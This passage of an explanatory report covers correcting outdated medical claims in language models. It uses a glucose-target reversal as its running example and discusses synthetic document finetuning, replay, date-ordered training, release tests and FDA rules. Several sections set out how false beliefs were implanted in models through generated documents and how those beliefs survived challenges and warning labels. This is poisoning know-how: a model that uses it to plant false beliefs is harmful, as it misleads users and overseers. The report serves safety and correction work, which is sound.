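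The model is then fine-tuned with LoRA on 40,000 of the generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model, not including training.

For the glucose claim, the description would give the starting threshold, the target range, the exceptions and the results of NICE-SUGAR. The documents could then include insulin protocols, nursing handouts, exam questions and emails between a pharmacist and a doctor. A doctor should check the description closely, because any mistake in it may reappear in thousands of documents.

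Varying the documents mainly helps the model answer questions about the claim's consequences. When Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model did much worse on those questions but about as well on direct ones. The implanted claim typically began to appear in answers once the model had trained on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and using more helped with the least plausible claims. For plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set worked about as well.

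As a side effect, this training makes the model bring up the subject when nobody has asked about it. After training on false claims about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, a model offered the drug as an example in advice on careers in health policy. The web pages reduce this problem, as does starting each generated document with a short marker that the model sees but isn't trained to produce. The model then learns to raise the subject mainly after the marker, which users never type. Even with both measures, the retrained model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

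Customers of a commercial service often can't train a model on plain documents, but they can use conversations instead. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on generated conversations that supported a false claim, and the models adopted it strongly, so the weak results in *FineTuneBench* are less likely to reflect a limit of fine-tuning itself. In a separate comparison, conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the exchange, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies.

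### Testing how deeply a model holds a claim

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, the extent to which a model treats an implanted claim like its other knowledge rather than merely repeating it. They test whether the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

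They compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts, because the method can't take in a whole narrative. The main experiments implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four classes:

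| Class | Example of a false claim | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held; no claim detected by the stricter probe |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held; three of five claims escaped the stricter probe |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but the stricter probe detected it |
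| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker under challenge, and the stricter probe detected it |

The indirect tests checked whether models applied the claim without being asked about it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models trained on synthetic documents usually answered in line with the false claim, and so did prompted models. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, even with many more edits for each fact.

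Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, by asking them to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and by having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. When trained models did give up a claim, it was mainly one that was obviously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text about it.

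Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had a Qwen model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and prompted it to look for contradictions, but it reversed its position in at most 10% of its answers.

For the third measure, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, after both prompting and synthetic documents. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the false claims, but that doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because the probes may have responded to wording. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary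 web pages do.

For the behavioral scores, a language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. A high score therefore doesn't mean that every answer used the new claim.

### From implanted falsehoods to corrections

Teaching a model a falsehood and teaching it a correction both require it to stop using a claim it learned in training. The cake experiment is encouraging because the model stopped using 350°F even in tasks that never asked for a baking temperature. A hospital model that reads patients' charts likewise needs to stop using an overturned claim even when no one asks about it.

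A correction should often be easier to implant than a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of how well training would implant it, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. A model trained on years of articles about NICE-SUGAR should already treat a target of 140 to 180 as plausible. For a guideline published after the model's cutoff, the closest comparison is false claims about events before the cutoff. These contradicted specific texts in the training data but not the model's basic knowledge, and they held well.

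The comparison is limited, however, because the 24 claims replaced facts that were still accepted, so the tests didn't cover what people used to believe. A model trained on 40,000 documents about the current glucose target might lose the target's history unless some of the documents describe it, with dates. The study also didn't test whether the original facts could still be extracted, so its results don't show whether training removed the old knowledge or only suppressed it.

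Slocum and colleagues found that warning labels did little to stop models from learning false claims. They put a notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In one version, they also identified the false parts. The models still absorbed all but the most obviously false claims, even though they could recognize the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Adding "superseded" to the top of old insulin protocols might therefore not stop a model from learning the old target. For the same reason, a training document that describes the old protocol at length and rejects it in one line is a poor way to teach the correction.

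### Forgetting and replay

Training on new text can damage knowledge that nobody meant to change, because different facts depend on the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and predicts the midpoint of a patient's target glucose range. Its output is a for a ward patient and a + b for an intensive care patient. At first it gives 140 for the ward, where the range is 100 to 180, and 95 for intensive care, which is the midpoint of the old range.

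Training on the new intensive care target must raise a + b from 95 to 160. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises each by 32.5, which also raises the ward prediction. Replay remedies this by mixing examples of the old material into the new training.

| Training | a | b | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | −45 | 95 | 140 |
| New target only | 172.5 | −12.5 | 160 | 172.5 |
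| New target, with ward examples replayed | 140 | 20 | 160 | 140 |

Replay doesn't need to be extensive. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that models kept much of their earlier knowledge when replayed text made up 10% of the mixture. For the same amount of replay, text covering a wide range of facts led to less forgetting. Developers who no longer have the original text can replay text that the model generates, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found to be an adequate substitute. It also reports that LoRA is not a safe alternative to replay, since a model that learns less from new text doesn't necessarily forget less.

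With an overturned claim, replay can also teach the old answer again. Let α be the share of new text in the mixture and c the share of replayed glucose documents that give the current target. If the new documents all give the current target, and new and old text mention glucose equally often, a model that fits the mixture perfectly gives the current target this probability:

p(current) = α + (1 − α) × c

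In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, c was 10%. When replayed text makes up half the mixture, the probability is 55%, and when it makes up a tenth, the probability is 91%. If the developer first clears the replayed text of documents that give the old target, the probability approaches 100%. This is much less work than cleaning everything the model originally learned from.

Text that the model generates needs the same cleaning, because it will contain the model's outdated answers. More selective replay could make the problem worse. *When to Review* (2026) describes a scheduler that brings an old example back sooner if the model has begun to predict it poorly. As soon as the correction started to work, the model would predict a 2004 article on tight glucose control less well, and the scheduler would bring the article back sooner.

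### Continued pretraining on a decade of web pages

In continued pretraining, developers resume a model's original training with newer text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated more than a decade of this using 114 collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the first collection, then updated them on each of the others in turn.

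They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of each model's perplexity to that of a model trained from scratch on text from the whole period. Zero means the two perplexities are equal, and 0.082 means the model's perplexity is about 9% higher.

| Test text | New text only | Half new, half replayed | Equal shares from every month so far |
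|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Web pages from the latest month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Earlier mathematics answers | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 |
| Earlier PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 |

Without replay, the models predicted older pages noticeably worse. Giving each period's text an equal share prevented this, but new text then made up less than 1% of the last update. Li and colleagues consider an even split between old and new text the best compromise for general web pages. Models trained with this split and a learning rate that shrank over the years roughly matched a series of seven models trained from scratch about every two years, using 2.6 times less computation.

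The last two rows show why no single share suits every subject. Replay helped with mathematics, where old answers remain correct, but it hurt with PyTorch, which dates from 2016 and changes quickly. Medicine includes both anatomy, which changes slowly, and treatment guidelines, which change faster. A developer could therefore replay much of the old text on anatomy and very little on glucose targets. *TiC-LM* did not test medical text, and perplexity doesn't show whether a model answers questions correctly.

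### Training in date order

Developers could present a model's main training text in date order instead of shuffling it. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained one model with 6 billion weights on web pages from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and another on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024. Both models trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and scored similarly on general tests.

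Fabre and colleagues then asked the models about facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020. On 2024 it did little better than guessing, although its training text covered that year. They suggest that older facts had an advantage because successive collections of web pages repeated them, which fits the frequency account. The ordered model, trained on text in date order, did best at each stage on the year before its latest text, but it lost some of its older knowledge.

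The improvement still left recent knowledge weak. Given two answers to a question about 2024, each of which had been right in some year, the ordered model chose correctly about 58% of the time. Its free-text answers were much better for popular subjects than for obscure ones, so a change to a rarely discussed guideline might have little effect on even a model trained this way. The ordered model's last year of text, which the shuffled model never saw, may also have helped it with questions about 2024.

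Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, found that training in date order also makes models faster to correct later. They trained small models on generated biographies in which people changed jobs and moved between cities. Models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact than models trained on the same records shuffled, mainly because each step of the update moved them further toward the new answer.

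Brief further training had a similar effect on a finished model. Zhao and Zhu trained Gemma-2-9B on a mixture of older records in shuffled order and recent records in date order. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and later corrections took fewer steps than in the original model. These records are much tidier than medical literature, where an article from 2015 may still recommend a target from 2004.

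### Filtering and dating the training text

Developers who train a new model from scratch can first remove the old claim from the training data. The simplest way is to filter text by date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models trained only on text believed to be available by a chosen date, to keep out information about later events. To remove an old claim, a developer would do the opposite and discard text from before the correction.

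In the example of 1,000 documents, filtering out those written before 2009 would raise the probability of the current target only to 67%, the same as adding a recent date to the question, because some authors kept repeating the old advice after 2009. The filter would also remove everything else written before 2009. Wrong dates cause further errors, as the paper acknowledges for its own models. If a hospital posted its 2004 protocol online in 2015, the filter could treat the protocol as written in 2015 and keep the old target.

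A filter can instead look for the claim itself, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the 900 documents with the old target and removes none of the others. The 45 it misses would remain alongside 100 current documents, so the current target would have a probability of 69%. For that probability to reach 99%, the classifier could miss only one of the 900. In practice it would also remove some current articles, because warnings against tight control usually include the old range. And it would probably miss a case report in which doctors start insulin at 125 mg/dL without mentioning a target.

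Filtering works better when the unwanted material is easy to identify. A developer can remove retracted papers by matching a collection against a database of them, but this won't catch every article that relied on those papers. When thousands of texts repeat a claim, adding correct documents may be more practical than finding every wrong one. If all 900 old documents remained, adding 8,000 that give the current target would raise that target's probability to 90%.

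Software that removes duplicates can also remove corrections. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each month's web pages, because comparing a month with earlier ones might discard updated pages in which only a few facts had changed. For example, a new edition of a guideline might differ from the last one by only two numbers. If the software keeps only the older edition, the model isn't trained on the correction.

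Putting the year at the start of every document has an advantage over filtering, because it can preserve the history. Zhao and Zhu show that the benefit depends on the order of training. They measure how much the year helps a model predict a fact:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

When the 1,000 documents are shuffled, knowing only whether a document is from before 2009 lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0.10, so training strongly favors using the date. In strict date order, the documents at any one point in training mostly agree with each other, so the year adds almost nothing and the model can ignore it. Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered models answered questions about the latest year well but did poorly on earlier years.

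Their solution was to shuffle the dated older records and then present the recent ones in order. Of the arrangements they compared, only this one gave high accuracy on both past and current facts. It also worked with generated descriptions of software tools, where the model correctly answered 98% to 99% of questions about the latest version and kept its knowledge of older ones. The models were small and trained on invented facts with correct dates, so a medical version would first need reliable dates for its documents.

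## Choosing a method and testing that the old claim is gone

Few hospitals can wait for a developer to retrain a model on clearly dated documents. The method they should use in the meantime depends on how urgent the problem is, whether there is a current claim to replace the old one, who can change the model's weights, how many claims are outdated, and whether anyone will later fine-tune or compress the model.

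### A decision procedure

1. If a stale answer could harm someone before the next model update, supply the current source today and withdraw the old one. Any other repair can follow.
2. If no current claim exists, as after a retraction, supply a dated statement that the question is open. Consider unlearning only if the model keeps repeating the old claim anyway.
3. If nobody involved can change the weights, keep the sources in place and test every new model the vendor offers.
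4. If someone can change the weights, count the claims. Synthetic document finetuning is the strongest candidate for up to a few dozen. For hundreds, or for advice that changes often, keep the knowledge in documents.
5. If others will fine-tune or compress the model, don't rely on an edit or on unlearning, and test the version they produce. Anyone who runs the model without the document collection will also lose the corrections in it.

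The limit of a few dozen claims comes from cost and upkeep. At about $80 a claim, generating documents for 40 claims would cost $3,200, and a doctor would have to check 40 descriptions. Slocum and colleagues' main experiments also implanted one claim at a time, so 40 implanted together might not hold as well. In fast-moving fields, the work would be continual. An alliance of American cancer centers updated its guidelines more than 200 times in one year, according to Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*.

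The next table sets the methods against the five requirements for dropping a claim.

| Method | Stops stating the old claim | Stops acting on it | Gives the current claim | Keeps the history | Spares other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current source in the input | Usually, if the old source is gone | Only if the search finds the source for that task | Yes, but often with details missing | Yes, with a dated archive | Yes |
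| Knowledge editing | On direct questions | Rarely | Short facts only | Untested | Less with each edit |
| Unlearning | Often | In code; untested in medicine | Only if the retain set contains it | At risk | Nearby facts suffer |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | On the trained questions | About half the time at best | Yes | Poorly | Varies |
| Synthetic document finetuning | Yes | Usually | Yes | Untested; the documents should include it | Mostly |
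| Newer model | Usually, for famous reversals | Untested | Usually, for famous reversals | Varies | Needs a full test |

Supplying a source works least well when the task contains nothing for the search to match, such as a patient's chart that never mentions a glucose target. Training on synthetic documents works better in these cases, but it takes longer and is harder to correct if the advice changes again. It therefore makes sense to start with sources and to use training only for the claims that sources don't correct.

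### Forty reversed recommendations in one hospital

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant on its own computers, using an open model and a search over its protocols. A review finds 40 reversed recommendations, 36 of which have a replacement. The other four have only lost their support. In three months, the hospital's supplier will deliver a newer model that it has fine-tuned and compressed.

On the first day, staff start by moving the old protocols to the archive, because an outdated document does the most harm when the search returns no current one. They then add the current guidelines with the dates when each is valid. For the four claims without a replacement, they add a short note on what happened to the evidence.

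The hospital's own protocols need the closest attention. Al-Dajani and colleagues' system, which checks whether cancer patients have had the right tests before treatment, stores each guideline as a separate, versioned set of rules. A hospital can add its own rules, which override the national ones in any conflict unless the software shows the conflict to the clinician. In such a system, a forgotten insulin protocol from 2005 would override the current national guideline.

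Staff also put all 40 corrections in the assistant's standing instructions. At 30 words each, the corrections add 1,200 words to every question, but the assistant then has the glucose correction even when the search misses it. In the belief-depth tests, models given a claim in their prompt applied it even when they weren't asked about it, though they often gave it up when challenged.

In the first week, the hospital tests the assistant twice, once as staff use it and once with the sources and corrections switched off. Suppose the second run produces old answers on nine of the 40 claims. The assistant relies entirely on the added text to answer those nine correctly, so they are the candidates for training. But training the present model on documents would help for less than three months. The hospital is better off sending the nine claims to the supplier and keeping $720 in reserve to generate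 training documents if the new model fails on them too.

When the new model arrives, staff run the same two tests on its compressed form and on the old model for comparison. They keep the sources even if the new model passes without them, because guidelines will change again before the next update.

### The release test

A release test determines whether a repaired or updated model can be put into use. The test needs six kinds of question, shown here for the glucose claim.

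| Part | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The glucose target for adults in intensive care | 140 to 180 mg/dL, with insulin from about 180 |
| Paraphrase | The same in mmol/L, in a nurse's shorthand, or with the old target as a premise | The same, with the premise corrected |
| Task that never names the claim | A chart with a reading of 125 mg/dL and a request to list what the team has missed | No insulin for that reading |
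| Challenge | A doctor who insists over four messages that tight control saves lives, citing the Leuven trial | The current target, with the trial's result reported accurately |
| History | The target many hospitals used in 2005 | 80 to 110 mg/dL |
| Unrelated knowledge | Ward targets, drug doses and general medical questions | As accurate as before the repair |

The third part also needs its control, the same chart with a reading of 200 mg/dL. For the other claims, testers can adapt published question sets designed to find outdated answers.

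Graders should sort the answers as current, stale, wrong in some other way, or unusable, and check the current ones part by part for omissions. The hospital should set a separate pass mark for each part of the test. If it averaged the scores, good results on general medicine could hide a failure on the charts.

### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose the model gives no stale answer to n independent questions. The highest stale rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies:

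(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 300, p is 0.99%; p is approximately 3/n. Only questions that could produce a stale answer count toward n, so the history questions don't count.

One stale answer in 300 raises the upper bound to 1.6%. To keep the bound below 1% with one stale answer, the tester needs 473 questions. Requiring a perfect score would also often reject good models. A model with a true stale rate of 0.5% would give at least one stale answer in 300 about 78% of the time.

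An overall bound can hide a bad result on one claim. If the hospital spreads 320 questions evenly over its 40 claims, each claim gets eight. A model that gave the old answer on one claim a quarter of the time would pass all eight questions on that claim 10% of the time. The most dangerous claims therefore deserve more questions. Fifty-nine clean answers on one claim put the upper bound on its rate of old answers at 5%.

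The calculation fails if the 300 questions are really 30 questions with ten wordings each. A model that answers one wording correctly will probably answer the next one correctly too, so the second answer adds little information. A standard correction is:

effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of wordings per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to different wordings of the same question.

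| Correlation ρ | Effective number of questions | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because every answer is the same, but can estimate it by asking the unrepaired model the same questions, since it should get some wrong. Varying the patient, the task and the person writing the question, and starting a new conversation each time, is better still. Paraphrases remain useful for finding weak spots, but ten paraphrases of one question shouldn't count as ten questions.

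Grading errors raise the upper bound on the rate of stale answers. If the grader misses a quarter of stale answers, finding none in 300 independent questions gives a bound of 1.3%. The bound applies only to questions like those in the test, so a hospital should draw many of its test questions from its staff's real requests.

### Whether an edit survives fine-tuning

A model that passes can later lose its correction when it is trained on something else. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited four models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or the older MEND, then fine-tuned them on unrelated questions. They compared 254 configurations, with up to 10,000 edits each. The table shows how often models gave the new answer after 1,000 edits from the ZsRE question set, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning.

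| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The score of the fourth model, Llama 3.1, fell from 82.2% to 63.4% after 1,000 MEND edits and fine-tuning with DoRA, a method similar to LoRA. Losses were usually larger with more edits. With 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J's score fell from 96.6% to 66.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA.

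These percentages are success rates for the whole set of edits, and some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many successful edits failed afterwards. The highest figure they highlight is 25.3%, for GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. But the success rate in that setting fell by 40 points, more than those failures could explain, so they must have scored answers differently for the two measures. Fine-tuning does undo some edits, but exactly how many is uncertain.

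AlphaEdit's edits generally wore off more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of AlphaEdit's design, because it stores new facts in unused directions that later training can freely change.

When an edit is lost, the model often gives a third answer instead of the old one. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained it on web pages that didn't mention the subject. Before the model had finished one pass through the pages, Apple's probability had fallen from 99% to 13%, and the top answer was Intel. Microsoft, the true answer, did not return to the top three. A repeat test that checked only for the old glucose target could miss this kind of failure.

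Holmov and colleagues found a mask that brought back most old answers in the same model that Wen and Zhang used. The missing original answer is therefore not enough to support Wen and Zhang's conclusion that the edit had erased it.

The two fine-tuning studies reached opposite results on whether freezing edited layers protects an edit. In Wen and Zhang's tests, freezing the edited layer and those near it preserved edits much better. In Cheng and colleagues' test of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the success rate was 90.6% after fine-tuning every layer but 60.3% after fine-tuning only the unedited ones. The studies used different editing methods and models, so a developer can't assume that freezing layers will work.

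Compression is another reason to test again. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined editing, unlearning and compression in 417 ways. They compressed Llama 3 8B to 4 bits with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and tried editing it both before and after. With the better order for each method, nearly all LoRA edits worked with AWQ but only 58% with GPTQ. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, differed by about one point, so that exam would not have revealed the problem. Unlearning generally worked better before compression than after, though rounding a model's weights to compress it can also restore unlearned answers.

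These results suggest repeating the full release test after any of the following:

- fine-tuning of any kind, even on a subject unrelated to the claims
- quantization, or pruning, which sets some weights to zero
- a new model version from the vendor.

A hospital should test the exact version of the model that its staff will use, after the last change to its weights. If the search, the instructions or a guideline changes, it should run a smaller test of the affected claims. Vendors may update a hosted model without notice, so a hospital that relies on one should run a short, fixed set of questions every week.

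### Rules for updating medical AI

The FDA already has a policy for a similar problem. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers of AI medical devices can submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

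The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the December 2024 version contains several rules worth copying. The FDA recommends that makers set the pass marks before testing. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the reasons, it should record the failure and not release the change. The maker should also compare each new version with both the previous one and the original. Otherwise, five updates that each lowered accuracy by one point could all pass, even though the model had lost five points in total.

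Developers should not see the test questions, and a maker that reuses them should explain how it will keep developers from learning too much about them. Likewise, if a hospital repairs a model after seeing which questions it failed, a pass on those questions would prove little, so the hospital needs new ones.

An overturned claim can be awkward to handle under such a plan. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, and so needs a new application. A guideline reversal also changes the standard for a correct answer, so a plan for a guideline assistant would presumably have to say in advance which organizations' new guidelines will change what counts as correct.

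The hospital's assistant might not count as a device. Decision support software can fall outside the device rules if it meets certain criteria, including that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and needn't rely primarily on them (Arnold & Porter, 2026). An assistant that shows the guideline passage and its date fits these criteria better than one that answers from its weights. Guidance from January 2026 also relaxed the policy on software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate (Covington, 2026).

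The rules for language models may still change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after release, among other topics, and asked for public comments (FDA, 2026). It had received hundreds by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### Contested claims and rollback

Some reversals will themselves turn out to be wrong. At the rate Herrera-Perez and colleagues found (19 of 415), that would be about two of the hospital's 40, though recommendations that guideline committees have already reviewed should be less likely to be wrong.

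A named group of clinicians should decide what counts as current, such as the committee that already approves the hospital's drug protocols. It should agree in advance which authority it follows on each subject, so that the decision doesn't depend on which guideline an engineer found first. For every claim, the hospital should log:

- the old and current wording, with sources and dates
- who approved the change, why, and who disagreed
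- the documents, instructions or weights that changed
- the model version and its test results.

The log also helps with later reviews of care. Al-Dajani and colleagues point out that auditors should judge doctors by the version of the guideline in use at the time.

How easily the hospital can undo a correction depends on where staff made it. To reverse one in the document collection, they change its dates of validity. A LoRA correction can sit in a separate, removable file, but removing a file that holds 40 corrections undoes all 40. After a long series of edits to the weights, it is safest to return to a saved copy and repeat only the edits still wanted. Contested claims therefore belong in the document collection. The hospital should also keep the last approved model ready to run and decide beforehand what would trigger a return to it, such as one confirmed stale answer about a dangerous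 drug.

Undoing a reversal usually means writing a new claim rather than restoring the old text. If a new trial showed that tight blood sugar control helps patients fed mainly through a vein, the current claim would cover only those patients and specify the trial's limits and monitoring. The old 2005 protocol would stay in the archive.

While authorities disagree, the model should report each position with its date and then give the hospital's own rule. If asked about glucose after cardiac surgery, it could answer: "The American Diabetes Association accepts 110 to 140 mg/dL for selected patients if their glucose doesn't drop too low. The Society of Critical Care Medicine would treat them like other intensive care patients. This hospital uses 140 to 180." If the hospital has no rule, the model should say so and refer the question to the responsible doctor. The release test should fail any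 answer that presents either position as settled or recommends a compromise range that neither body supports.
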